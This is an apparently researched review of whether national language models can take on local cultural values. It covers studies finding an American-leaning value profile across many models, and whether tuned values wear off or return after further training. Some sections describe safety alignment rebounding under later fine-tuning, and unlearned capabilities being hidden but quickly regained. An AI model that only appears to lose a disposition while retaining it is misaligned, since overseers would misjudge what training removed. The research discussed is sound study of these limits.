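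A Sri Lankan project, *LKValues* (2026), took the value categories for its Sinhala and English training data from its own survey of Sri Lankans. A model helped write the examples, but people guided the work and several groups checked the results. *LKValues* concludes that a low-resource language needs both culturally grounded examples and general instruction data, and that the training settings have to suit each model. This approach at least teaches the intended values, which none of the translated Indian datasets was designed to do.

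Two of Agarwal and colleagues' cases suggest that translation isn't the only cause of the lean towards American answers. The multilingual model Aya learned from a large amount of text originally written in many languages, yet its answers still leaned towards those of Americans. So did those of Krutrim-2, which an Indian company apparently trained from scratch. The researchers suspect the overall balance of the data, since most of the web text used in pretraining comes from Western users and a small number of local examples can't outweigh it.

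### Models developed at home

If foreign weights caused the American lean, models that a country trains from scratch should not have it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Ernie and Kimi, and ten from American ones. The study used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, abortion or euthanasia are justifiable, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (getting what one deserves), loyalty, authority and purity.

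The researchers standardised each set of answers to remove any general tendency to rate high or low, then computed its cosine similarity to the answers of individual Chinese and American people. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin did not significantly affect the gap in the main comparison.

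The next table shows how much a match between the person's country and some feature of the test raised the similarity.

| What matched the person's country | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the survey | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona in the prompt | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Country of the model's developer | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Asking in Chinese and telling the model that it is Chinese each raise its similarity to Chinese people and lower its similarity to Americans. If these effects add up, they would narrow the gap on the World Values Survey from 0.30 to about 0.22, but the model would still be more similar to Americans.

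The gap on the World Values Survey came largely from a few questions. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and they found beating children and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from care, which the models and the Americans rated far above everything else.

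The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence than the World Values Survey. Even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so part of the gap on the questionnaire must come from how varied the Chinese answers were. However, Haslett and colleagues found a larger gap for every model than for the Chinese average, and the World Values Survey questions do not have this problem. The first comparison using the survey questions left out five models that always refused at least one question.

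A lean this strong in Chinese models can't be due to foreign weights alone, though it may still have foreign sources. Haslett and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which they did not test. About half the text on the web is in English, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of its GPT models. Developers everywhere also train models to be harmless, which is nearly the same as being caring, the quality that Americans rated highest. If the last explanation is right, an Indian or Indonesian team would reproduce part of the lean by giving its model the standard harmlessness training, whichever base it chose.

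"American" may also be too specific a label for what the models share. In their comparison of 106 models, Zhang and colleagues grouped people's value profiles into five types and found that countries differ mainly in how many people belong to each. Models from different countries clustered tightly at the edge of the human range and were more alike than the people of any one country. The large commercial models were closest to the optimistic and open-minded types, while small open models were scattered less predictably. A model close to those two types will resemble whichever country has more people of those types, without having learned anything specific from that country.

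### Has any national model moved?

The clearest evidence of national differences comes from Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 72B) whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Each statement counted towards one or more of six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power or preference for long-term over short-term goals. On all six, the Chinese and American models differed in the same direction as the Chinese and American populations. For example, the American models generally agreed with banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended not to.

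The size of these differences means little, because the comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. Agreeing and disagreeing with a statement earned opposite scores, so the two groups' results were bound to be nearly opposite. The direction of the differences is informative, since six matches out of six would happen by chance about once in 64 tries if the dimensions were independent. They are not fully independent, however, because one statement can count towards several dimensions. The same four models also decided which dimension each statement belonged to, and the four people who checked a sample of these labels came from America and Europe.

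This can be reconciled with Haslett and colleagues' results, because Chinese and American models can agree on most questions, mostly on the American answer, and still differ along national lines on the rest. The small effect of a model's origin on its World Values Survey answers also suggests this. But Negru and colleagues studied models that Chinese companies had trained themselves, with control over pretraining and far more data than most national projects have, so their result is not direct evidence that a team starting from Gemma or Llama could achieve the same.

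No published study appears to show a national model with a foreign base whose default values moved clearly to those of its own population. Aryabhatta comes closest in its similarity scores, which went from 0.11 lower for Indians than for Americans to 0.02 higher. But it also became worse at Indian etiquette than the Gemma model it was compared with, and its opinions may only have become less definite. A convincing case would need a model that matches Indians better than its own base does after the same instruction training, while moving away from Americans, and that gives recognisably Indian advice when the prompt doesn't mention India. It would also need training data in which Indians express their opinions. Most models tested so far had no such data, so their failure shows that training on Hindi alone does not give a model Indian values. How far good local data could move them is still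 unknown.

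## Does the original value profile return after further training?

A national team that changes its model's default values also needs the change to last. Developers usually keep training a model after its release, for example to teach it tax law, and this might bring the old values back. The relearning test uses the speed of their return as evidence about the first fine-tuning. If an old disposition returns faster than a similar model can learn it from scratch, the first fine-tuning hid the disposition rather than removing it.

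### How to measure what is left

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus applied this reasoning to human memory in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write his result as

Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L,

where L is the original learning time and L_t is the relearning time after a delay t. For a language model, one can count training examples instead of seconds:

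savings = 1 − (examples needed to restore ÷ examples needed to teach afresh).

Suppose a team has tuned a model to give Indonesian answers about divorce, and 100 examples are enough to bring back its old answers. A similar model that never gave those old answers needs 400 examples to learn them. The savings are 1 − 100/400, or 75 percent. Savings of 0 would mean that having given the old answers before doesn't help the model relearn them, and 100 percent would mean that it never lost them. Savings would be negative if the tuning made the old answers harder to learn.

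The number of documents needed for first learning (the 400) is much harder to establish than the number needed for relearning (the 100). Ebbinghaus could time his own first attempt, but nobody knows how many pretraining documents a model needed to form its view of divorce, so researchers need a second model for comparison. The two models should also start from similar answers. If the tuned model still gives the old answer a quarter of the time and the other almost never does, part of the tuned model's lead was visible before any retraining. Murre and Chessa's proof that savings don't depend on the target level of mastery also assumes a steady rate of learning. Language models often improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a study should fix several targets in advance and report the results for all of them.

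### The argument from unequal datasets

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuning is fragile because its data are so few beside the pretraining data. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, in which probable passages take few bits. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between a very large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small fine-tuning dataset D₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly it compresses each of them, after adjusting for scale. If the team then adds a little unrelated data D₃, the theorem says that

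dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|.

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as". The model's grip on the fine-tuning data therefore loosens roughly k times as fast as its grip on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force F stretches the weaker spring further:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL,

with ΔD_KL standing for the change in distance between the model's output and dataset i. For the Qwen-based SEA-LION that was trained further on regional text, k would be 360. For a few thousand instruction examples it would be far larger.

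The theorem predicts that a model will forget local training sooner than pretraining. It does not predict that the model will return to its original state, as the spring analogy suggests, because the fit to both datasets gets worse. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas developers use them one after another, and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution.

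It is also unclear which values a national model would return to. The pretraining data would pull it towards the base model, but most teams start from an assistant that a company such as Google or Alibaba has already post-trained. That post-training is also tiny compared with pretraining. If Indonesian values wore off because the fine-tuning that added them was so small, the company's values should wear off too, and users might end up with a base model's changeable opinions.

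### Forward, backward and rebound

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues gave three Llama base models SFT on one dataset at a time, covering general instructions, truthfulness or safety. They saved each model after every third of the data and collected each saved version's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward alignment) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (inverse alignment). Training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, but the difference ranged from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229).

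A lower loss may partly reflect easier text, because the two directions train on different answers and the earlier versions' answers might be more predictable. All the saved versions had also been through some SFT, so training backward never took a model as far as its base.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for rebound. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on a smaller number of negative reviews. The models with the most positive training started out the most positive, but their positivity fell fastest and they ended up the most negative. The fall then slowed and levelled off. A parallel test with safe and unsafe answers gave the same pattern. The first drop was steeper in the larger of the Qwen models tested (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained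 on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 or 2.5 trillion.

These experiments concern safety, sentiment, truthfulness and instruction following, not the values of any country. They also fit the idea of a return to the original model only loosely. Training on negative reviews pushes a model in a definite direction, so a fast drop may just mean that larger and better-trained models learn anything faster. The pull of pretraining alone also doesn't explain why a model would overshoot its original behavior by more after being trained further in the opposite direction.

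Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation, in which rebound depends on the model's present state. Let p be the share of answers that express the trained value, and let C be how concentrated the wording of a group of answers is, from near 0 for varied wording to 1 for a single fixed phrase. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

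R = (1 − p) · C_other − p · C_trained.

Suppose an Indonesian model gives the local answer 90 percent of the time, almost always in the same words (C = 0.8), and gives other answers the other 10 percent of the time, in varied words (C = 0.2). Then R is 0.02 − 0.72 = −0.70, a strong push away from the local answer. If the local answers were as varied as the others, R would be only −0.16. The new training data have their own effect, which adds to this one.

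The formula works the same way in reverse. If a model gave the foreign answer 90 percent of the time, always in the same words, further training would push it equally strongly towards the local one. Rebound would therefore not be evidence that pretraining values are deeper than others. For a national team, the choice of training data matters in practice because fine-tuning on stock answers to a few questions should be easier to undo than fine-tuning on varied data. Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of safety data.

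They also found that when later training weakened a trained behaviour, models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. This happened with safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment. An Indonesian profile that had faded might therefore also return quickly after training on a few local examples. Fast relearning of the old values suggests that they have a special hold on the model only if the speed-up is greater than for values that fine-tuning had added.

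### Traces of forgotten facts and languages

Researchers who try to remove knowledge from models for privacy or safety reasons have often found that it returns after a little further training, because the model had stopped showing the knowledge without losing it. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) cites one study in which a model was trained to behave like another that had never had a certain capability, yet regained that capability faster than the other model learned it. A survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), reports that some of what looks like forgetting happens because the model stops using knowledge it still has, and that this can be reversed.

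Zhou's experiment shows how to tell whether a model relearns a fact faster because it learned that fact before or because the question is familiar. It used invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. One copy of a small Qwen model learned the fact. A second was trained on the same names and answers but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three then learned many unrelated facts, until the first copy had forgotten much of what it knew. On retraining, the first copy relearned the fact in about 18 percent fewer updates than an entirely new fact required. Having learned the wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the result.

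In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) found savings of similar size in speech recognition. They imitated international adoption by training models on German speech and then switching entirely to French. The models' accuracy in German fell to 25.9 percent, about what they would have scored without the audio. Yet they relearned German in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models trained only on French needed to learn it, and in 12.8 percent fewer than models that had switched from English to French. The second comparison is more informative because those models had also lost a first language.

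The trace of German was mainly in the lowest layers, which process raw sound, and the higher layers kept almost none of it. A language model's view of divorce presumably depends on much more abstract processing, so it might leave a weaker trace, but nobody appears to have checked. Both results are far below the invented 75 percent. With savings of 14 to 18 percent, the tuned model in that example would need about 330 to 345 examples instead of 400.

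How much of the original value profile survives may depend on how long the new training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output but could still interpret them. Their internal representations of those rules decayed only after far more training. The number of training steps was proportional to 1/η for the first change and 1/η² for the second, where η is the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the first change would therefore take ten times as many steps and the second a hundred times as many.

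The same thing happened in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. Its French deteriorated within 100 steps. If French returned to the training data at that point, the model recovered it at once, but after longer training on English it relearned French much less easily. If values behave like this, a short round of SFT would mostly hide a model's old values, while long continued pretraining could gradually remove them.

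### Drift back and drift anywhere

Fine-tuning can also change a model's values unintentionally. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and measured their values before and after with 60 questions about religion and authority, self-expression, individualism and gender roles. Each model answered every question 20 times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was, for example, more secular than a fixed reference answer. The 0.6-billion-parameter model drifted by 0.119 from its starting values and the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.077. Training on medical and legal text also changed the models' values. When the researchers rewrote the training examples to express suitable values, the drift from mathematics fell by 35 and 43 percent.

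This is a useful warning to a ministry that plans to add a mathematics or law module to its national model. It isn't evidence that old values return, because drift here means distance from the starting point in whatever direction. (These models had no earlier cultural fine-tuning to lose, either.) To detect a return, one needs three measurements: the original profile o, the tuned profile t and the profile n after further training. The share of the way back is

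r = (n − t) · (o − t) / |o − t|²,

where the dot multiplies the two shifts coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Take a map with two axes, an original model at (3, 0) and a tuned one at (1, 0). If further training moves it to (3, 0), it has drifted by 2 and r is 1, a complete return. If it moves to (1, 2), it has also drifted by 2, but r is 0. At (−1, 0) the drift is again 2 and r is −1, so the model has moved even further from its old values.

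On its own, a positive r is weak evidence of a return, because half of all random movements on a map with two axes point at least slightly back toward the original profile. Further training can also make a model more neutral in general, which would look like a return if the original model was neutral.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring direction. They fine-tuned two aligned models on different selections from a set of harmless instructions, then measured how far each fine-tuned model was from its pretrained and aligned versions. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left Llama 3.1 8B closer to the pretrained model than training on examples with moderate gradients did (a distance of 0.51 versus 0.68), and farther from the aligned one (0.14 versus 0.06). The Qwen model showed the same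 pattern with smaller differences.

So the kind of data affects which way a model drifts, though these figures compare data selections with each other rather than with the model before training. The examples with the strongest effect were also mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordy style. Some of what returned may have been the way the model answered, not its disposition.

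### A test for cultural values

No published study appears to have tuned a model to a country's values and then tested whether its original values return. A good test would be to take a model whose value profile is well known, tune it to one country's values until its default answers to both survey questions and requests for advice change, and then continue training it on data unrelated to culture.

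In the earlier divorce example, tuning lowered the share of "justifiable" answers from 60 to 30 percent. Suppose neutral training then raises it to 42. Suppose also that a comparison model, which had always been near 30 percent, rises to 36 after the same training. The comparison model had no higher figure to return to, so 6 of the tuned model's 12 points probably came from the data. That would mean the tuned model has gone only 20 percent of the way back, rather than the 40 percent it would seem to have gone without the comparison. If the comparison model also reached 42, there would be no sign of a return.

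Such a comparison model is hard to find because so many models show the lean towards self-expression that Nguyen and Ahmad measured. The test could therefore focus on religion and tradition, where models differ more. Researchers could also pretrain small models on different texts, as Tice and colleagues did to study the behaviour of AI systems, but this costs much more.

A cheaper design follows the adoption experiment. Researchers would tune one copy of a model to country B and another to country C, tune both to country A, and then count how many examples each needs to learn B's values. Only the first copy has held those values before, so if it needs fewer examples, the difference must come from its earlier tuning. However, B's values would come from only a few thousand examples, while a model's original profile comes from trillions of tokens of pretraining. The original profile could therefore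 leave a trace even if B's values did not.

Neutral data are also rare, since even the ordinary instruction datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used changed models' opinions. If a tuned model drifted towards American answers on data like these, it could be learning them from the data. The original model should therefore go through the same training for comparison. The clearest evidence for a return would be if the same data moved the tuned model towards the original profile and the original model away from it.

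The test should also include role play, because survey training can make personas answer alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training compresses many outlooks into a narrow part of the model's activations. If the compression destroyed the differences between personas, those differences should return slowly or not at all. If they reappear after a little neutral training, the personas probably survived, as the selection account predicts.

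Every comparison would need several runs. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if their answers differed by no more than 0.03 on a standard measure, but then found that models with identical training histories and different random seeds differed by 0.040.

A model could pass one half of the test and fail the other. Its Indonesian values might survive any amount of training on tax law, but a few dozen examples of the old answers might restore those answers completely. If only the ministry updates its model, it would mostly care about the first result. If it publishes the weights, as many national projects do, it can use the second to judge how easily someone else could change the values back.
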